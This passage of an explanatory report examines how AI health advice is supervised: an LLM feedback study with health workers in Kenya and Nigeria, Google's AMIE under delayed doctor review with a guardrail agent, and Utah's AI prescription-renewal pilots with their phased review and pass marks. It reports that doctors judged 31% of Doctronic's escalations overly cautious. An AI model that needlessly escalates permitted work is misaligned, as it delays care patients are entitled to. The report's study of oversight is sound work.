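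This is a form of re-examination that compares the same worker's plans for the same patient with and without AI, so differences between workers or clinics cannot explain the results. During the opening weeks, a software error always showed doctors the original plan first, so the table includes their ratings only from later visits, when the order was random. For 59 patients, academic physicians from a local university and teaching hospital also judged the plans from the files.

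| Measure | Original plan | After AI feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic doctor: plan not fully appropriate | 64.2% | 63.3% | No clear change |
| Clinic doctor: needed diagnosis missing | 42.6% | 42.6% | No change |
| Clinic doctor: needed medicine missing | 38.3% | 35.8% | Better |
| Clinic doctor: care instructions missing | 41.1% | 38.9% | Better |
| Clinic doctor: tests of no clinical use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 | Worse |
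| Plan lacks a medicine in the doctor's own plan | 65.6% | 64.2% | Too small to be sure |
| Malaria test for a patient without malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | Better |
| Urinary infection test for a patient without one | 7.1% | 10.7% | Worse |
| Anaemia test for a patient without anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | Worse |
| No test for a patient with anaemia | 10.0% | 9.8% | No clear change |
| Wrong treatment for the test result | 7.4% | 7.0% | No clear change |
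| Academic physicians, 59 files: plan not fully appropriate | 63% | 48% | Better |
| Clinic doctors, same 59 patients: plan not fully appropriate | 93% | 90% | No clear change |

The workers thought the feedback was very good. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. They reported LLM errors in only 0.5% of visits, but in a survey at the end of their time in the study, more than half said it sometimes made errors. Workers who reported an error during a visit had to write an explanation, which probably discouraged reports. A programme that relies on staff to flag bad AI advice could therefore miss most of it.

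The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare these suggestions with the clinic doctor's plan. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought their plan closer to the doctor's. They were therefore only slightly better at choosing good advice than if they had picked at random.

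Workers could also misapply good advice. In one case, the LLM's advice was to give malaria treatment only after a positive test. The worker instead removed the test from her plan and kept the medicine, for a patient who did have malaria.

Missing information explains only a little of the poor advice. When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's account of the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the doctor's.

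### Why the judges disagreed

The academic physicians had the clinic doctor's notes and all the test results as well as the extension worker's notes, but they had no contact with the patient. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. After AI feedback, workers did more to address the condition, and the academic physicians gave them more credit for this than the clinic doctors did.

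The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks. But the clinic doctors had talked to the patients, and may have judged that more treatment would not solve the problem they came in with or that they would not keep taking the medicine. The study cannot show which doctors were right because nobody received treatment based on the workers' plans.

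The clinic doctors had themselves ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who tested positive, so a plan could match the doctor's and still miss the illness. The 59 files were a selected group in which the clinic doctors had seen serious problems or large differences between the plans. With so few patients, part of the gap between the two groups of judges could be due to chance.

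AI feedback can make supervision harder by improving the records supervisors use to judge the work. If an officer adds a missing detail because of an alert, a reviewer cannot tell whether she examined the patient more carefully or only wrote more down. To find out whether AI is helping patients, a programme also needs re-examinations and must follow up enough patients to see whether they recover.

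### Newer models and trials under way

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies examined care given in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced those they tested. A newer model would probably give unsafe advice and unhelpful suggestions less often, but it would not by itself make officers act on good advice or record a sign they had overlooked. Even a large improvement in advice would be hard to detect in outcomes that are already rare.

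Tests on written cases can make a model look more useful than it is in a clinic. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that models outperformed clinicians on written cases in Kenya, and cites a study in Rwanda in which models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. But a written case already contains facts that a health worker would have to get from a real patient.

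More trials in clinics and communities are coming. EVAH's *Research Projects* lists evaluations that Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation chose after a February 2026 call for proposals. They include a cluster-randomised trial among frontline health workers in two Indian states and another in Ethiopian primary care, where facilities will switch between working with and without the AI. Other projects will study AI advice in pharmacies in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Tanzania. In Malawi, BIOTOPIA will compare the iCHIS software with and without AI for children with pneumonia, which CHWs in the Malawi and Mali audits often failed to recognise.

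## Google's AMIE under a doctor's delayed review

In Kenya and Nigeria, health workers saw the patients and an AI checked their plans. Google has tested the reverse arrangement, in which its research system AMIE interviews the patient and a doctor checks AMIE's plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that collects a patient's history but may not give her advice about her own case until a doctor has approved it. In a study with patient actors, this version did better on most measures than clinicians working under the same rule. Doctors' edits to its diagnoses made them worse more often than better.

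### From interview to advice

The design is modelled on how American doctors oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but have less training than doctors. Its central rule bans "individualized medical advice", which Vedadi and colleagues define broadly to include any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms or results, and any recommendation of tests, medicines, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to her.

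The interview is a text chat in three stages. AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, first asks about the main complaint and the patient's medical history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. It then summarises the patient's answers, asks her to correct or add to them, and explains that a doctor will review the case.

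A separate component, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it. Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer despite its instructions. If the guardrail agent finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. In tests on chats from an earlier AMIE study, its judgements matched medical students' labels 96% of the time. However, the labels were uncertain, since three students agreed with one another only 80% of the time and the researchers used the ratings of the two who agreed most.

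After the chat, a third component writes up the case in a fixed order: the patient's account, any measurements she reported, a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. Doctors call this a SOAP note, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The software then turns the note into a plain-language message to the patient.

The doctor reads the transcript, the note and the draft message on a review screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. She can edit everything except the transcript. She then either sends the message or refuses it and asks for a follow-up consultation, and she remains responsible for the decision. This is prior review, which Utah has also used for some AI prescriptions.

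In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain. Near the end of the chat, AMIE asked if it had missed anything, and she said she had twice vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. AMIE replied that this could be significant. When she asked about cancer, it said it could not discuss specific possibilities and that she would receive a doctor's instructions by email. In its draft, AMIE correctly named a peptic ulcer as the most likely cause and recommended an urgent endoscopy and an acid-reducing medicine. The reviewing doctor added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned. But neither the draft nor the doctor's addition included advice to avoid ibuprofen, which she took for headaches and which can make ulcers bleed. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who took the same scenario did advise against painkillers of that type.

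### Saving the doctor's time

Some other services have doctors supervise the chat as it happens. Vedadi and colleagues cite Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so a doctor has to be available whenever a patient writes. With AMIE, a patient could describe her symptoms at midnight and a doctor could review her case in the morning along with several others. The doctor also doesn't have to ask the routine questions, write the first draft of the note or wait for the patient to type.

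Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could review five cases in the time three consultations take. But reviewers in the trial refused to send AMIE's message in one case out of 15. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average time saved per case would fall from 40% to about a third.

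Even the 60% figure may be optimistic for ordinary practice, because it compares two separate studies and its baseline is a typed consultation, which is probably slower than talking. Reviewers also found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and whoever handled the billing at the same time. AMIE's notes were much longer than those of human clinicians and took slightly longer to review.

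### The trial with patient actors

The trial used 60 invented cases. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 doctors in this comparison had about five years of independent practice at most. The other group was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All 40 clinicians had to withhold individual advice, as AMIE did, and write their own note and patient message.

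Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews. A third group, of 19 doctors, then scored the results. A Gemini model also marked the diagnoses and plans against an answer key.

| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
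| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (marked by AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan (marked by AI) | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The score covered ten warning symptoms per case that examiners thought worth asking about. Good clinicians would not ask about all ten, so a score below 100% is normal. All three groups produced weak plans and often failed to recommend more urgent care when the case called for it.

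The figures on withheld advice are less certain than they look, because only one evaluator judged each interview and the boundary of what counts as advice is unclear. The evaluators found definite advice in none of AMIE's interviews, 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 15% of those by doctors. One doctor told a patient that he would order blood work before any reviewer had seen the case. A borderline AMIE reply suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure.

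AMIE's notes also contained invented or wrongly remembered details, at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 14% and 21% in the two clinician groups. In one case AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked gallbladder inflammation too low. The reviewer has the full transcript and can catch such an error by reading it closely.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, which goes against the habits of doctors in particular. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think. Google had built AMIE for this task. Typed chat also favours software that can easily produce long, sympathetic replies. The actors worked from scripts with known answers, whereas real patients may be vague or have several problems at once. Google's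 parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study and employed its authors.

### What the reviewing doctors changed

Reviewers sent AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, but they often edited the work first. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan. They typically added an important test, recommended more urgent care or shortened the note.

The independent doctors then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. Edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 cases, worsened them in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time. Edits more often helped the human clinicians' diagnoses, improving them in 12 of the doctors' cases and 10 of the other group's.

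Part of the difference may be that AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer mistakes to correct and more good answers they could make worse. The reviewers may also have been less accurate than AMIE at diagnosing from a chat. Outside diagnosis, their edits improved AMIE's advice on follow-up but tended to make its choice of tests worse. Vedadi and colleagues also found, in a closer reading of the cases, that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. A warning about when to go to hospital, like the one for the woman with stomach pain, could matter a great deal to a patient without improving the score for diagnosis.

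The reviewers' high approval rate is weak evidence that the advice was good. The independent doctors considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In another 43%, they thought the message needed different editing. Doctors disagree about such decisions, and the two groups may have had different settings in mind, such as an emergency department or a family practice. The reviewers also had no special training. They could only send a message or request a consultation, and they told interviewers that they wanted other options, such as telephoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

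### A clinic study with a doctor watching

Google has since tested AMIE with real patients, but under live supervision rather than delayed review. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which took place in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days beforehand, and at the end of the chat AMIE told them which diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards. This arrangement could not save doctors time, since each patient needed one physician to watch the chat and a clinician to provide the care.

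Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. The supervising physicians never stopped a chat, though they had instructions to do so if the patient was in danger or very distressed, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already identified those who needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study therefore cannot show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

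Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when supervisors added to what AMIE had told patients. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

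Eight weeks later, researchers checked the patients' records for a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included it for 88 of the 98 patients and ranked it first for 55. Physicians who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinic's. They saw no clear difference in the safety of the plans, but found the clinic's more practical and cost-effective. The clinic staff had the advantage of being able to examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's transcripts.

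In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician reported having no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit, partly because research staff had to email it. Under delayed review, the patient would keep waiting for advice until a doctor read the case, so a service would need a deadline for reviews and someone to notice when a doctor missed it.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial with Included Health, an American health care company, to compare conversational AI with standard practice in online care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

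### A health worker who must call before treating

A CHW under AMIE's rule would question and examine a sick child, then phone a doctor before naming an illness or giving any medicine. Under iCCM, she treats common illnesses without asking anyone. Ethiopia's HEP Assist adds a phone call, but only when the worker feels unsure. Vedadi and colleagues describe India's ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers CHWs' questions. It passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. A compulsory call would also cover cases where the worker is confident but wrong.

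The number of calls might be manageable. CHWs in the Malian Red Cross programme held about 66,000 sick-child consultations a year. At ten minutes a call, that is 11,000 hours, or about six full-time doctors. Timing is the harder problem. AMIE's reviewers can let cases collect because the patient has already left, but a mother who has walked to a CHW's house needs an answer before she goes home. If the line is busy or there is no signal, a child with pneumonia goes without the antibiotic that the CHW has in her box.

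The doctor on the telephone would also depend on the CHW's findings. CHWs in Mali often miscounted breaths, and a doctor who heard a wrong count could approve the wrong treatment. AMIE's reviewer has a similar problem, since the software cannot examine patients and relies only on what they type. But she can see from the transcript which questions were left out, and a CHW's register rarely shows this.

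In emergencies, the CHW's protocol has an advantage over the version of AMIE in the trial. A CHW who finds a danger sign refers the child at once, without anyone's permission. The woman who had vomited what looked like blood received no emergency advice until the doctor's message. AMIE's ban on individual advice includes referrals, so a guardrail agent that applied it strictly would remove an instruction to go to hospital. A service that used this design would need to exempt a fixed list of danger signs, so that the software could send patients with those signs to emergency care without waiting for a doctor.

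## Utah's AI prescription pilots

In Google's design, a doctor approves every message that AMIE drafts, no matter how good its earlier drafts were. Utah's prescription pilots also start with doctors approving each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect. If the software does well, doctors check its decisions only afterwards, and eventually they check only a sample.

The pilots take place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state suspends a rule for one company for a limited time and studies the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, and the agency that normally enforces the rule must sign each agreement. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division agreed to let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 12 months, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. Doctronic also offers a free health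 chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. Its renewal service opened in January 2026.

### What the software may renew

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which has been signed despite its title, allows Doctronic's software to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

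The drug list has 192 entries. Some are vitamins and allergy tablets, and many treat high blood pressure, diabetes or depression. Five prevent blood clots, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding if the patient's health has changed. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

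A patient opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and searches a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether she has had any new illness or the blood tests the drug requires. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it gives her an email address for technical support but does not renew the prescription or connect her with a doctor.

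Much of this depends on the patient's own account. In May 2026 the office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to her existing health record. It compared the advantages of having the record with the information American doctors normally have when they renew a prescription.

Every renewal carries a doctor's name, but the name may be little safeguard once prior review ends. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not pursue a doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if her only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber. The office's questions-and-answers page nevertheless describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". Patients can still sue, but for these renewals the state has given up the threat to a licence that normally makes a prescriber careful.

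### Three routes to a doctor

The software must automatically escalate a case if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests that the drug is causing problems. One precise trigger is a more recent prescription in the pharmacy database with a different dose or schedule. For complexity, the agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" but doesn't give them. Nobody outside the company could use this wording to decide whether the software should have escalated a case, whereas a supervisor can check a CHW's referral against a ticked danger sign.

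Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and Doctronic has to show them the option throughout. This is more useful to people who already feel uneasy about their medicine than to someone who does not know that her new stomach pain matters and came to the website to avoid an appointment.

The pharmacist has the last chance to intervene. Each renewal is labelled as AI-produced, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Pharmacists work outside the company and may know what else the patient takes. But they also fill many prescriptions, and they do not see the patient's conversation with the AI unless somebody sends it to them.

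### How the review loosens

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards. The agreement sets no deadline for that review. In the third phase, doctors read 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

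Press accounts often give terms that differ from those in the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* says the software decides "without direct human oversight" after 250 cases. Doctors do stop approving cases in advance at that point, but they still read the cases of 1,000 patients. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives 250 renewals for each drug class, which was not in the signed text.

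However, it is close to the current rule. Under the state's changed terms, each group of medicines moves to the next stage separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office approves. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have approved at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the whole list has done so.

The change matters most for drugs that few people take. Suppose 4% of renewals are for drugs that prevent clots. A total of 250 renewals would then include ten for those drugs, and if doctors agreed with all ten, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%. With 250 renewals for clot-preventing drugs alone and no disagreement, that upper limit falls to about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

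Under the original agreement, Doctronic had to report how often doctors agreed with the software, how often prescriptions reached the pharmacy, and what share of requests the software approved. The agreement set no targets for these measures. The approval rate is also an odd measure of safety, because software that approved every request would score 100%.

### Legion's pass marks and hard stops

In March 2026 Utah signed a narrower agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs the software may renew, most of them antidepressants. The agreement excludes lithium, antipsychotics, sleeping pills and any drug that needs a new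 blood test or heart tracing before renewal.

Legion's software must hand the case to a human if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or mania, a pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, or a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. These are hard stops, like CHWs' danger signs, because any one of them is enough. An auditor can look for them in a transcript, but the software still has to recognise suicidal thoughts in what the patient types.

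The follow-up after a hard stop is less impressive. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If that means office hours, a patient could wait three working days just to enter the queue. Someone who has mentioned suicide would need a much faster route to emergency help.

Legion also has numerical pass marks. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the software in more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with a pass mark above 99%, before monthly random sampling begins. Of the 13 drugs that TechRepublic names, 11 are also on Doctronic's original list. Requests for the same antidepressant could therefore be subject to a strict pass mark at Legion but no stated mark under the terms Doctronic signed.

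### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published results for Doctronic in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the software, so at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations.

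Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, which makes about 19 justified and nine unnecessary escalations per 100 requests. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces, the state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. An unnecessary escalation here means a video appointment for the patient, a much smaller burden than many families face when they follow a CHW's referral.

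The two figures for renewals, 91% and 97%, describe the same decisions. The economics blog Marginal Revolution gave only the higher figure and said the results looked "very reasonable". Which figure is used matters more when a pilot has a pass mark. To leave the first stage, Legion needs agreement above 98%, and newer pilots that start treatment need at least 95%. The table applies both pass marks to Doctronic's results, although neither was a condition of Doctronic's pilot agreement.

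| Way of counting agreement | Result | At least 95%? | Above 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals and escalations, first doctor | 85% | No | No |
| Renewals, both of two doctors (estimate) | 85% | No | No |
| Renewals, first doctor | 91% | No | No |
| Renewals, at least one of two doctors | 97% | Yes | No |
| Only disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk count as failures (early cases) | 100% | Yes | Yes |

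The first row combines the disputed renewals with the 31% of escalations that doctors thought unnecessary. A pass mark based on this combined figure would push a company to escalate less, which the state doesn't want at this stage. If only renewals counted, a company could raise its score by escalating every doubtful case. Doctronic must report the two rates separately, so the state can at least see which is happening.

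The estimate in the second row accounts for the fact that a second doctor read only the renewals that the first had questioned. This extra reading could raise the score but never lower it. The first doctor objected and the second approved in 6% of renewals. If the two doctors are interchangeable, the first approved and the second would have objected in about another 6% of renewals, so both would approve only 85%.

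By the same reasoning, two doctors would disagree with each other about 12% of these renewals, which makes Legion's 98% a very high requirement for a single reviewer. Legion could meet it because its patients are simpler or because its software escalates more of the hard cases. Its reviewers could also be approving renewals they would have questioned in their own practice, and the rate alone would not reveal this.

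For the last row, the state relied on a published medical risk scale. After about three months, according to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company had rated every reported disagreement as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Such ratings are useful because a disagreement, such as a doctor wanting a recent blood test, does not always mean there was a dangerous error. But rating the risk requires another judgement, and Doctronic supplied the analyses. The office also had no reports of serious safety incidents, though a patient slowly harmed by a drug may never connect the harm with the renewal.

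None of these measures shows whether the software was right, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the doctor and the software would agree, and both could be wrong. In Malawi, observers who did not examine the children themselves made the same kind of error when CHWs overlooked fast breathing.

### What 250 cases can show

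Legion's first stage requires agreement above 98%, so a company can pass with up to four disagreements in 250 cases (98.4% agreement), but not five (exactly 98%). Software with a true disagreement rate of 3.6% would still pass about one time in 20.

The table gives the chance of passing each stage for software with different true rates, assuming the cases are independent and the reviewers are consistent. The pass mark for 1,000 cases allows up to nine disagreements.

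| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing 250 cases | Chance of passing 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 4% | 3% | Almost zero |

Software that disagrees with doctors 2% of the time does not meet the 98% standard, yet it would pass the first stage almost half the time. The 1,000-case test would nearly always detect the failure, but it takes place after doctors have given up the power to stop a prescription in advance. The prescriptions would already have gone to pharmacies, including about 20 that a doctor would have questioned.

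A stricter first stage, with more prior review, would take more of the doctors' time and make patients wait longer for routine medicines. For a vitamin or an allergy tablet, retrospective review is probably quick enough to correct most mistakes. But a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can do serious harm before anyone reads the file, so there is a good case for setting the number of renewals reviewed in advance separately for each drug group, and making it higher where an error is dangerous.

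The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Doctronic planned to train its AI on clinical outcomes, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. If it does, the software will start approving some requests that it used to escalate, and the earlier agreement rate does not measure how well it handles them. The signed agreement does not require the count to restart after such a change.

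Sampling in the third phase is even less likely to find rare errors. If two of a month's 1,000 renewals are dangerous, a random 10% sample will miss both about 81% of the time, and a 5% sample about 90%. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases will not find them either, because the software approved them. Doctors could draw more of their sample from renewals of risky drugs, or from patients who later went to hospital.

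### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. They had learned of it only after patients could use it. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the prescriber has to look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug no longer works. Without this check, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also wrote that financial motives had taken precedence over patient safety.

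The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone, 2026). He said that after six months he often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued that the pilot already operated at the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal. Practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. The state denied any financial interest in the outcome, and reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. It also invited the board to review the data and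 future proposals.

This answers the call for an immediate suspension better than it answers the underlying objection. A doctor's approval protects patients in the first phase, but it does not establish whether the software is safe without that approval. The American College of Physicians focused on this issue in its own letter, asking the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

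The board may also be comparing the software with a better kind of renewal than many patients get. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. Where that is true, a chatbot that asks about side effects and allergies every time could be an improvement. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, explains that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. The software does not replace these visits. How much patients would lose depends on how strict the limit on consecutive renewals is.

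There was little evidence before launch. Doctronic's own staff had compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. That study tested whether the software could diagnose a new complaint, which it is not allowed to do in Utah, and did not test renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first.

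The results after launch were not independent either. Doctronic's own doctors judged the software in the first five months, and the company cannot move to automated renewals unless they mostly agree with the software. They may have judged fairly, and they questioned 9% of the renewals. But the Malian Red Cross supervisors, who had less at stake, scored their own CHWs far above what an outside team found. No independent evaluation was planned when the *JAMA Health Forum* article appeared in March 2026, but the state had started one by the time Fierce Healthcare reported the results. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

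As a result of the dispute, the medical board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. The office publicly credits the board with raising concerns about how the office supervises the prescribing pilots.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, all of which could eventually operate without a human reviewing each decision (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions. Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's or Legion's because it diagnoses acne and starts treatment.

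Nolla's software can choose only among approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes prior review for the first 100 patients, daily retrospective review for the next 500, and then review of a weekly sample.

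The office's general description of pilots that start treatment is stricter in some ways. In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, doctors must check at least 10% of cases each month.

Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations, which meets the 95% mark but not the higher one set for Legion. If the state applied the 95% mark to only 100 cases, the software could pass with five disagreements even if the true disagreement rate were about 10%. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams. The requirement that the software miss no hard stops could matter more, but its value depends on how many patients with a hard-stop condition use the service.

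In these newer pilots, the state can also tighten supervision again. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Once it does, autonomous prescribing pauses and humans again review every case. Doctronic's original agreement allows the state to demand a plan or end the pilot, but does not provide for a return to an earlier phase.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) covers the October announcement, which included outside evaluators. They will vet new proposals, and independent auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and test the software's safeguards. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme.

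The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla allows the company to give auditors patient-level data once it has removed the patients' identities. This solves the problem of company doctors assessing their own employer's software. But the auditors would still be reviewing records, so to learn what a patient left out, they would have to arrange for someone to contact her. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, as Doctronic had done in its own terms.

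No pilot appears to have moved beyond prior review.

| Pilot | What the AI does | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common medicines | First phase; in July 2026 doctors still reviewed every renewal |
| Legion | Renews selected psychiatric medicines | Agreement signed in March 2026; no reported move past the first 250 requests |
| Nolla | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes skin treatments | Launched in September 2026 and starts with prior review |
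| August AI | Renews prescriptions | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Designs pelvic floor exercise and care plans | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

Doctronic told Perrone in July that it expected to move to automated renewals soon, but the separate count for each drug group makes that harder. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The office can grant up to two more years, and it says it must decide on each continuation.

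## Consumer chatbots that nobody supervises

Far more people get AI health advice from unsupervised consumer chatbots than from any supervised service. A chatbot can tell a person with a tight chest whether to go to hospital, and no clinician sees the exchange before or afterwards. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic's software may not renew even an allergy tablet without a doctor's approval until doctors have checked 250 of its decisions on that group of drugs.

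### What the companies offer and what they check

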